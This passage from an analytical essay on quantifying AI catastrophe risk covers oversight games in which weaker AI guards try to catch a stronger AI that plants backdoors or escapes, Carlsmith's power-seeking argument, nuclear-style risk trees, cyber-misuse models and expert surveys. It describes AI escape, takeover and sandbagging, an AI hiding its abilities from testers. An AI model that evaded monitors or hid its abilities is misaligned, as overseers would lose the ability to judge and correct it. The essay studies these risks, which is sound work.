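Adding a link makes every step smaller and easier to oversee, but it also adds another step that can fail. Two links work best in the game that favours the Guard. In the even game, one link is best, because the Guard in each step is slightly weaker than its opponent and loses at least half the time, however small the step, so a long chain will almost certainly fail somewhere.

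Engels and colleagues also solved the problem exactly for a game that heavily favours the Guard. Let q be the odds that Houdini wins a single link. When q is tiny, the chance that the chain breaks is close to nq, and q is proportional to 10 to the power Δ_g/(400n). The best n is therefore the one that makes n × 10^(Δ_g/400n) as small as possible. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

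$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{\Delta_g \ln 10}{400\, n^2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^* = \frac{\Delta_g \ln 10}{400} \approx \frac{\Delta_g}{174}$$

In such a game, a developer should use about one link for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 links, and a numerical search found nine. Engels and colleagues tried only equal steps, and another spacing might do better. If the rest of the model is right, their success rates are therefore a lower limit on what a chain could achieve.

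### Results at a gap of 400 points

Putting the fitted slopes into this calculation gave Engels and colleagues a best success rate for each game at a general gap of 400.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds | Houdini wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | the Guard | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Debate | the Guard | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | the Guard | 9.4% | 90.6% |

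Debate has much the highest success rate, at 51.7 per cent, but that is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin picks the right answer half the time. Villagers who vote at random in Mafia have no such 50 per cent floor, so that game's 13.5 per cent is not really comparable with Debate's score. A wrong verdict on a quiz question is also different from an AI escaping control.

All four rates fall further as the gap widens. In the forum post, Engels and colleagues put the chance of success close to zero for gaps beyond about 1,000 points. If they mean to include Debate, the formula is wrong there, because the judge could still be right some of the time by tossing a coin. An Elo curve can fall to zero, so it can't represent a game in which guessing guarantees some chance of success.

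The rates also depend on something that "a gap of 400" leaves out. Suppose that the first Guard has general ability g, and that straight lines with intercepts a_G and a_H describe the two roles. In a single link, Houdini's lead is then

$$H(g + \Delta_g) - G(g) = (a_H - a_G) + m_H \Delta_g + (m_H - m_G)\, g$$

The last term disappears only if the slopes are equal, which they are not in these games. A more capable first Guard does better across the same gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the Guard's slope is steeper, but worse in Backdoor Code. The percentages in the table therefore apply to a particular starting point, and a company beginning with a much better overseer than those in the experiment should expect different results, even if its target is also 400 points away.

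The slopes are probably more useful than the percentages to someone designing oversight. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for games in which the Guard starts ahead and gains more from extra ability than Houdini does. Debate came closest to this. In Backdoor Code, the Guard started ahead but did not gain more from extra ability than Houdini did.

### Beyond the tested models

The Compton constant is about a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much higher one would score than today's overseers on Chatbot Arena. A 400-point lead there means that voters prefer one chatbot's answers to the other's about ten times out of eleven, which would be a big improvement in a chatbot but need not mean superintelligence. Voters can also reward only what they recognise as better. An AI whose reasoning they could not follow might gain little from being right, and its rating would then understate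 its ability. Engels and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in the counting game. They suggest that some of the models that did not fit the curve had high ratings because people liked their style, not because they were more intelligent.

The tested models span only 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it, and any chain that covers such a gap must include at least one model outside the tested range. The effect of a small error in a slope grows with the gap. Suppose that the true slope for Houdini in Backdoor Code is 0.5 lower than the fitted one. Over 400 points, this takes 200 points off Houdini's lead and multiplies the Guard's odds by 3.2. With a single link, success would be 26 per cent instead of 10, while an equal error in the other direction would make it 3.4 per cent. In their abstract, Engels and colleagues give the four rates to a tenth of a per cent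 with no margin of error, which suggests far more precision than the method can deliver.

Backdoor Code contains a specific reason to distrust the straight line. Houdini wins only if its altered program works as the rules require and the Guard then misses the fault:

$$P(\text{Houdini wins}) = P(\text{program works}) \times P(\text{Guard misses the fault} \mid \text{program works})$$

Many of Houdini's attempts failed before the Guard saw them because the programs did not work. Engels and colleagues found that more capable models did better because more of their programs worked. A given Guard was no more likely to miss the fault in a working program if a stronger model had written it. If that continues to hold, Houdini's win rate against a given Guard should level off once nearly all its programs work. None of the tested models had reached that plateau, so the fitted line keeps climbing.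 On this evidence, the 10.0 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic about the game.

Running the games again on newer models would be a good test of the lines. AI companies have released far stronger models since April 2025, so researchers can now measure some of the range that Engels and colleagues had to extrapolate across. A plateau in Backdoor Code should be one of the easier things to find.

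### Games as a stand-in for the world

Engels and colleagues write that role-playing an escape in Wargames is very different from escaping, and that it would be "premature" to draw conclusions from the high escape rates. Every player starts with the same background story, which mentions that the AI is secretly planning to get out, so the Guard already knows what a real overseer would have to discover. The researchers also chose the rules, and repeatedly tightened them to make the game harder for Houdini, without much effect. The referee is a language model that tends to produce stock fiction. A scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in about 12 per cent of the transcripts, and the character seems to come from a website where people chat with invented characters.

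Some flaws in these games make oversight look better than it is. In Backdoor Code, as the paper describes it, the Guard examines only programs that contain a fault, so a Guard that raised the alarm every time would never lose, though no company could use it. Real overseers also have to be right repeatedly, and Engels and colleagues point out that an error rate below 1 per cent could still be disastrous for an organisation with national security responsibilities.

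No humans played the games, so their place on the scale is unknown. This matters because the first trusted overseer in any real chain would presumably answer to people. Humans might do better than the models did. Engels and colleagues report that the faults in Backdoor Code were typically obvious to human reviewers and much simpler than those in real software, which is spread over many files.

Companies that use AI to check AI do not always have a weak model oversee a stronger one. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how OpenAI has a model review every change its staff propose to internal code. The reviewer and the AI that writes code are parts of the same model, so the gap in ability is roughly zero. The reviewer does much better when it can see the whole codebase and not just the change. Deployment also revealed complications that fixed tests had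 missed. A slope measured on short, self-contained programs is little guide to this kind of oversight, and it could be wrong in either direction.

A deeper problem is that winning these games does not make the overseen model trustworthy enough to be the next Guard. Villagers who vote out the Mafia player have caught one opponent once, and a judge who picks the right answer has not changed the debaters. In a real chain, each Guard would have to make the model above it reliable, presumably by training it, and then confirm that this had worked. The games measure only detection, which is part of that job, so multiplying the separate win rates could overestimate the chain's chance of success.

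Multiplying the win rates also assumes that the links are independent. In the two-link chain, where each link holds with probability 0.76, the chain holds with probability 0.58 if the links are independent. If both Guards have the same weaknesses and always succeed or fail together, the probability is 0.76. If one link tends to fail when the other holds, it could be as low as 0.52. Dependence also changes the best number of links, so the advice to use two in this case depends on the assumption of independence. When all the links succeed or fail together, extra links add no risk of failure, and adding more and more of them would push the chance of success towards 0.91.

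Sudhir (2025) had already argued, in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, that existing oversight experiments, most of them on debate, do not generalise to other methods. Sudhir proposed a common score for how much an oversight method favours telling the truth over deceiving. Engels and colleagues partly meet Sudhir's objection by using four games instead of one. Their results also support it, since which side gains more from extra ability varies between the games.

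In the forum post, Engels and colleagues respond to most of these criticisms by asking for better games. They call the present ones relatively simple and say that the most important next step is to apply the framework to more realistic settings, such as the training of models with human feedback. They write that only then would the framework's win probability serve as an estimate of the chance that a powerful AI escapes, so they do not claim that 48 or 91 per cent is the Compton constant. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, have since studied how oversight scales in a training setting, using a lie detector to pick out suspicious answers while the training data are being labelled. Their method differs from the four games, but it is closer to the kind of oversight that a real chain would need.

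### Where Tegmark's 90 per cent comes from

In May 2025, The Guardian reported that Tegmark had made calculations like Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This is the best-known number linked to the Compton constant, but it does not appear in the table as an overall result. The sentence in The Guardian is the reporter's paraphrase. In the direct quotations, Tegmark tells companies to calculate the percentage but does not give one himself. PC Gamer's weaker wording, "could pose its own threat", comes from this report. Neither article explains the calculation.

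Even if Tegmark started from the games, his 90 per cent would rest mostly on his own judgement. Houdini wins 90.0 per cent of the time in Backdoor Code and 90.6 per cent in Wargames at a gap of 400 points, and the Guardian mentions the paper right after his figure, but the match could easily be a coincidence. In Debate, Houdini wins 48.3 per cent of the time at the same gap, and at a gap of 1,000 points the forum post implies something close to 100 per cent. To get a single figure out of the games, Tegmark would have had to decide which of them most resembles real oversight and how far a superintelligence would be above its first overseer. The experiments settle neither question. He would also have had to get from the chance of an AI winning a game to the chance of an AI threatening humanity's existence.

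He could equally have reached that figure from an old argument for expecting to lose control, which needs no experiments. An interviewee in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) illustrated it by saying that people keep tigers in cages, and not the reverse, because people are cleverer. The same speaker credited Turing with concluding in 1951 that superintelligent robots would end up in charge by default. Anyone who finds this convincing might say 90 per cent without seeing any results from models playing Mafia.

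Tegmark gave such estimates before the games existed. According to Improve the News' *Max Tegmark*, a digest of his public claims, he said in January 2021 that humanity had a 50 per cent chance of going extinct this century if it lost control of AI. That figure is a conditional probability of extinction, so it doesn't show that his estimate rose from 50 to 90 per cent in four years. The 90 per cent is best read as his credence, like those of Hinton and Amodei, rather than as a measurement from the games.

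## Estimating by breaking the catastrophe into steps

The newspaper reports of Tegmark's 90 per cent did not explain how it was calculated, so a reader who disagrees with the figure cannot tell which part of the calculation to dispute. In the 1970s, reactor engineers wanted to know the probability of a severe nuclear accident, but too few had occurred to estimate it from past accidents. They divided the accident into smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that sticks, many of which happen often enough to measure, and then combined the probabilities. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Researchers have since tried to apply it to AI, but most of the steps there have no record of past failures.

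### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree begins with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, according to whether that system works. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the letter A stands for the initial fault and each further letter for another failure. The paths AE, ACE and ACD all end in damage to the reactor core. Path AB leads into a second tree, because on that path the reactor has failed to shut down. The analyst multiplies along each path, then adds up the paths that end badly:

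$$F_{\text{core damage}} = \sum_{\text{paths}} f_{\text{initial fault}} \times \prod_k P(\text{failure}_k \mid \text{everything earlier on the path})$$

Here f is a frequency, in faults per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), so F is a frequency too.

A fault tree supplies the probabilities at the branches. It works backwards from the failure of a system to its possible causes. These are joined by AND gates, where every cause must occur for the system to fail, and OR gates, where any one is enough.

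Suppose that a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency water comes from two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, through a single valve. Each pump fails one time in 100 when needed, and the valve one time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The water fails to arrive if both pumps fail or the valve does, which comes to about two in 10,000. If the operators then have an even chance of cooling the core some other way, this path contributes

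$$10^{-3} \times (2 \times 10^{-4}) \times 0.5 = 10^{-7}$$

core damage accidents per reactor-year, or one in ten million. Nobody could measure such a rate directly, but engineers can measure how often pumps fail.

### What a shared cause does to the multiplication

The weak point of that calculation is the word "independently". The two pumps may stand in the same room, and a flood would stop both. Suppose that a flood or some other shared cause has a 0.001 chance of disabling both pumps, and that each pump also has a 0.009 chance of failing on its own. Each pump still fails about one time in 100, so its test record looks the same as before. But the chance of losing both is now

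$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108$$

which is eleven times the earlier figure. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each pump's failures, but for more than nine-tenths of the occasions when both fail together. Buying a third pump hardly helps. With independent pumps it would cut the chance of total failure from one in 10,000 to one in a million. With the shared cause, the chance falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100.

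Multiplication still works if the second number is the chance that the second pump fails given that the first has failed. That chance is about 11 per cent, and 0.01 × 0.11 gives the same answer as before. The mistake is to use the second pump's ordinary failure rate, which is the only one that testing the pumps separately can measure.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the founding work of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. Two years later the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz et al., 1978) called the study a conscientious and honest effort and its method sound. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities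 were too high or too low, but was sure that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated".

Lewis and colleagues cited thin data, faulty statistics, and an inability to put numbers on shared causes. Other errors, by contrast, overstated the risk. The study did not account for people improvising during an accident, as operators had done in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and where a number was uncertain it often used the cautious value a regulator would choose. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which errors were larger. They also noted that nobody can prove a tree complete, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study estimated.

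The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. The industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study was too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, if at all, and was more likely too pessimistic.

The study's trees had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC was not paying enough attention to either. Six months later, both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening, and the core partly melted. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits this accident with restoring the study's reputation, though a study can rank the dangers correctly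 and still get the total risk wrong.

### Predicted and experienced core damage

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan revived the argument about totals. Critics divided the number of core damage accidents by the years reactors had run, and got rates well above those in plant risk assessments. A report for the NRC, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), gives both kinds of figure.

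| Basis | Core damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| World accident record, as various authors count it | 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ |
| US record: one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years | about 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Recent risk assessments of US plants | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, averaging about 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The US record is too short to settle much about whether the predicted accident rates are right. If every US plant had always had the average predicted accident rate, there would still have been a 17 per cent chance of at least one accident in that time. Siu and colleagues estimate from the US record that the rate is between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁴, a range that overlaps the predictions.

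The worldwide accident record is harder to explain away. At the predicted US average, about 14,500 reactor-years of operation should have produced 0.7 accidents. The lowest count in the report is three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), and the chance of three or more at the predicted rate would be about 4 per cent. Siu and colleagues object that this treats all reactors as alike. Chernobyl was a Soviet design, they note, and many plants have made repairs because of past accidents and risk assessments, so their old accident rate is a poor guide to the present one. The objection is fair, though it comes from the regulator whose methods the critics were attacking. The worldwide rate could be too high for a modern American plant, but that does not show that the assessments are right.

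The pump problem arises again in counting the accidents at Fukushima. Three reactors there suffered core damage, and some of the critics counted them as three independent accidents, although the same earthquake and tsunami struck all three. Others counted them as one. Analysts face the same choice when they assess risk in advance, and one who overlooks the possibility of a tsunami will multiply three small probabilities as if the failures were independent, and so underestimate the chance of all three happening together.

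Two teams can also reach different risk estimates for nearly identical plants. In August 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the nuclear industry, published a report comparing Wolf Creek in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, two nuclear plants built to the same standard design. According to the plants' own reports, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Real differences between the sites may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

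### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022). He estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems will have sought power against their designers' wishes and caused an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He split this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

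| Premise | Probability | Running product | Chance that the story stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, and afford to build, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 0.80 | 0.52 | 13% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power than to build a version that has the tendency but still looks worth deploying | 0.40 | 0.21 | 31% |
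| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results | 0.65 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 | 8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.3% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022, a year after he first made the report public, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

This is an event tree with one path to catastrophe, and the last column, calculated from his numbers, shows where the tree branches off to safety. He thought the most likely ways to avoid catastrophe were that nobody would be able to build such AI by 2070, or that building AI that doesn't seek power would not be much harder than building AI that does. The first is more about timing than safety. Assuming the first two premises are true leaves 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent. This conditional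 figure is closer to the Compton constant than his overall estimate is.

The product moves a long way when its parts move a little. Someone who is ten points more worried about each of the first five premises, and certain of the last, gets

$$0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 \times 0.75 \times 0.50 \times 1 \approx 0.13$$

or 13 per cent. Someone ten points less worried about all six gets 1.6 per cent. Few people could say why they hold a credence of 0.40 and not 0.50 on such a question, yet shifts of that size separate two answers that differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith could have doubled his estimate without changing his mind much about anything.

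### Do long chains push the answer down?

Critics of this style of argument call its characteristic error the multiple-stage fallacy. They make two separate complaints, and both have some force.

Most people are cautious about giving any claim a probability close to 1. If a forecaster never goes above 0.9, a catastrophe split into ten steps can get a probability of at most 0.35, even if all ten steps are certain. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers a closely related topic with a different set of claims. For example, it lists as a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Someone who gave an extra step like that a probability of 0.8, without raising any of the others, would lower the total by a fifth.

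The other complaint is the pump problem in a new setting. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that controlling advanced AI is hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a probability of 0.8, and if it is easy, 0.1. Taken separately, each step has a probability of 0.45, and multiplying the three gives 0.09. But the difficulty is common to all of them, so the right answer is

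$$0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.26$$

nearly three times as high. Learning that the first step has happened should make the forecaster suspect that control is hard, and raise the other two probabilities accordingly.

Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so his formula does not contain this error. His numbers still could, if he chose 0.40 for the fifth premise without really imagining a world in which AI systems were already doing enormous damage on purpose and every earlier hope had failed. His total of 5 per cent follows from the probabilities he gave to the escape routes, which are in the last column of the table. A critic who finds the total too low ought to be able to point to an escape route that deserves less than Carlsmith gave it, such as the 31 per cent at the third premise.

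Breaking the catastrophe into steps also protects against overestimating the risk. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Anyone who has just read a vivid account of an AI takeover may need to see six uncertain steps written out. Splitting a question does not always make the answer too low, so it seems best to estimate both the whole and the parts, and to look for the reason when the two results differ.

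### Routes that the chain leaves out

The next objection is that the chain covers too little. Like the previous objection, that the chain requires too much, it suggests that 5 per cent is too low for AI catastrophe as a whole. Carlsmith considers one route to catastrophe. He writes that there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI", including other existential catastrophes, and he pays less attention than some authors to very sudden leaps in ability.

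Risks from independent routes accumulate as they do over repeated trials. Adding three further routes at 2 per cent each to Carlsmith's 5 per cent brings the total to nearly 11 per cent. Engineers sometimes include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has thought of, and they have needed one. According to Siu and colleagues, analysts focused for years on reactors running at full power, until a French study in 1990 found that reactors at low power or shut down could, in some conditions, be about as likely to suffer core damage.

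Carlsmith can reply that he never claimed to cover every route to catastrophe. That is a good defence of his paper, but not of people who quote his 5 per cent as the probability of AI catastrophe. If his numbers are right, the probability from all routes combined is at least 5 per cent. But a forecaster who adds other routes can push the total as high as she likes by inventing enough of them and giving each a few per cent.

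### From a benchmark score to a distribution of losses

More recent work has moved to dangers where some of the steps have a record. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a general method that they developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In a companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each of the nine models has the same four factors:

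$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker per year} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

AI can raise all four. If it made each just 50 per cent larger, the expected loss would be five times as high.

The most fully tested model covers a ransomware attack in which criminals steal a small company's data, encrypt its files and demand money. To estimate the attack's probability of success, the researchers chose steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying files out. The criminals must succeed at every step in the model, and each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded.

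They began with a baseline, the loss to be expected if AI gave criminals no real help. Crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies supplied the numbers, and a specialist checked them. (To find out whether such checks were worth anything, they once falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to a reviewer. He objected to all three.)

Next they needed to link what an AI can do in a test to how much it would help a criminal. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real security flaws. From each they picked five tasks of increasing difficulty. Then they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor's value if a given task were the hardest the criminals' AI could do. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest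 and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range.

A computer turned each estimate into a curve. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used one whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the curve. It then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, combined the values into a yearly loss, and did the same again many times. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's numbers together. The thousands of losses that come out of such a procedure form a distribution, from which a reader can take the share above any sum of money.

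The spread of this distribution comes from the experts' uncertainty about averages, not from chance variation from year to year. It can therefore support a claim like "we are 90 per cent confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion", which Murray and colleagues use as an illustration. In their abstract, however, they present the method as producing a different sort of claim, such as that damage next year has a 90 per cent probability of exceeding $1 billion, which the distribution can't support. The difference matters most when one very bad year could outweigh many ordinary ones. They acknowledge that their method probably understates the risk in such cases and advise modelling extreme losses separately.

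### What the cyber models found

The researchers ran each model with two levels of AI. The lower level was the best AI available in October 2025, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 55 per cent of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solving 12.5 per cent of BountyBench, and the higher was a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. Expected losses were higher with the 2025 systems than with no useful AI in seven of the nine models, and losses from phishing by amateurs rose the most. Losses were considerably higher still with the hypothetical AI. Far more capable systems have appeared since October 2025, so the lower level no longer describes the AI that criminals might obtain.

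Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one model, small-company ransomware. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five invented specialists. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. When multiplied together, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times Claude's. If the humans were right, the other eight models may therefore understate the danger. It is not known whether they were right, and one of the nine experts gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.

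In two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses were lower when criminals had AI. The machine's estimates came with the explanation that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the drop comes from how the mean is calculated. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, and the machine tended to replace them with narrow, symmetric ones. If the best guess is 10 attackers and the range is 1 to 100, the formula gives a mean of 23.5. If the range is 5 to 15 and the best guess is still 10, the mean is 10, so someone who looked only at the means would think AI had driven away more than half the attackers.

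The human estimates were lopsided too. In the ransomware model, at least three-quarters of the draws fell below the average, because a minority of very high ones pulled it up. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions. They hope experts will instead use the published numbers to find where they disagree, and the models already seem useful for that.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for less precision. They guide an assessor through a workbook: first a systematic search for hazards, then the tracing of causes and effects forwards and backwards from each one, with a written record of the reasoning and its uncertainties. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the assessor places each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude, and can estimate the likelihood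 from

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Bands reflect poor knowledge better than decimals do, but multiplication widens them. If the assessor knows each of the three factors only to within a tenfold range, the product has a thousandfold range. That may be enough to tell a trivial risk from a terrible one, but not to distinguish Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent from his later 10 per cent.

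### Why misuse is easier to model than loss of control

The middle factor in that formula assumes a person who misuses the AI. Criminals were attacking companies long before they had AI, so the modeller has a baseline. Experts can estimate how much AI would raise a known number of attacks, and the modeller can later check their estimates against what happened. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses stay flat, the modeller has made a mistake somewhere and can look for it.

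Permanent loss of control of an AI has no baseline. Murray and colleagues briefly concede this but still believe their method would carry over, because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. That is plausible for an AI copying itself out of a company's servers, since researchers can test each step of the copying. It is much less plausible for people gradually handing over decisions to machines, because that process has no first step. Murray and colleagues would also need to choose scenarios differently, because they favour attacks that have been common in the past.

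The step probabilities would also rest on less evidence. In the ransomware model, an expert can compare "gets into the network" with thousands of real intrusions. Experts have only opinion to go on for Carlsmith's fifth premise, that harmful power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC to avoid using the method to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data and a way to quantify the uncertainty. A loss-of-control model would currently lack both, though it could still show which safeguards depend on each other.

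Shared causes are also a worse problem here. All nine cyber models assume that benchmark scores show what an AI can do. If testers failed to bring out a system's full ability, or the system deliberately performed below it (which researchers call sandbagging), all nine would understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a fuller model, the probability of such a failure would outweigh any other parameter. In misuse cases, a criminal's plans do not affect how the AI behaved in testing. But an AI that meant to escape would have a reason to hide its abilities from testers, so the estimate would be most likely to come out too low when the danger was greatest.

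## Estimating by asking experts and forecasters

Carlsmith reached his 5 per cent estimate by combining six separate judgements. Most people who give a probability of AI catastrophe name a single overall figure, which people in the field call a p(doom). A p(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, though people differ on what counts as comparable.

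A survey collects many of these credences. The organisers describe an event, ask each person for its probability, usually as a percentage, and report the median (the middle answer) or the mean. The result shows what respondents believed that day. It is evidence about AI only if they know something relevant to the question.

### AI researchers since 2016

The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers on the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, according to the group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Nearly half of them estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment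 of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question.

The next edition came out in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024, so respondents had not seen the AI systems of the following two years. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent.

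The median had doubled in fourteen months, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent once half of them say 10 or more. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. In December 2024, with three wordings combined, 51 per cent did. The mean rose by only about two points.

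The answers also vary widely around the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the newer survey answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter answered 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Many individual researchers were also uncertain. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

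### Who replies

Only about one in ten of the invited researchers answered the newer survey. If half of those gave a probability of 10 per cent or more, they make up about 5 per cent of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, depending on how the other nine-tenths would have answered. Nobody expects a bias that extreme, but a moderate one would change the headline result. If 30 per cent of the non-respondents would have said 10 per cent or more, the overall share would be 32 per cent instead of 51, and the median would fall back below 10 per cent.

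The direction of the bias is unclear. The big AI companies now publish fewer papers at the venues that AI Impacts draws on, so the survey probably includes too few of their staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But people who expect AI to become very powerful may also be more afraid of it.

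Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised how AI Impacts framed the question. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, later replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method is, perhaps partly because the group had described it too briefly. A better description would help readers judge the survey, but they still wouldn't know what the nine-tenths who didn't respond think.

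Answers to similar questions depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety, gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. At a Harvard event on the subject that was open to non-experts, the audience's median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the difference. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank box. Some people who answered near the middle may have meant "I don't know", as survey respondents often do when they answer 50 per cent.

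*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes giving the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models were probably trained on the published surveys, so their 10 per cent estimate should not count as independent support for the researchers' 10 per cent.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on various threats to humanity, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency.

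The participants spent months on the questions and had money at stake. Forecasters can't be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so the Institute paid them partly for predicting what the other forecasters would say. This method is called reciprocal scoring. The hope is that people who think hard will move towards the truth, which makes the truth the best guess at what others will answer. If there is little evidence, forecasters may do better by guessing the conventional answer.

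The two groups ended far apart on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the spread:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

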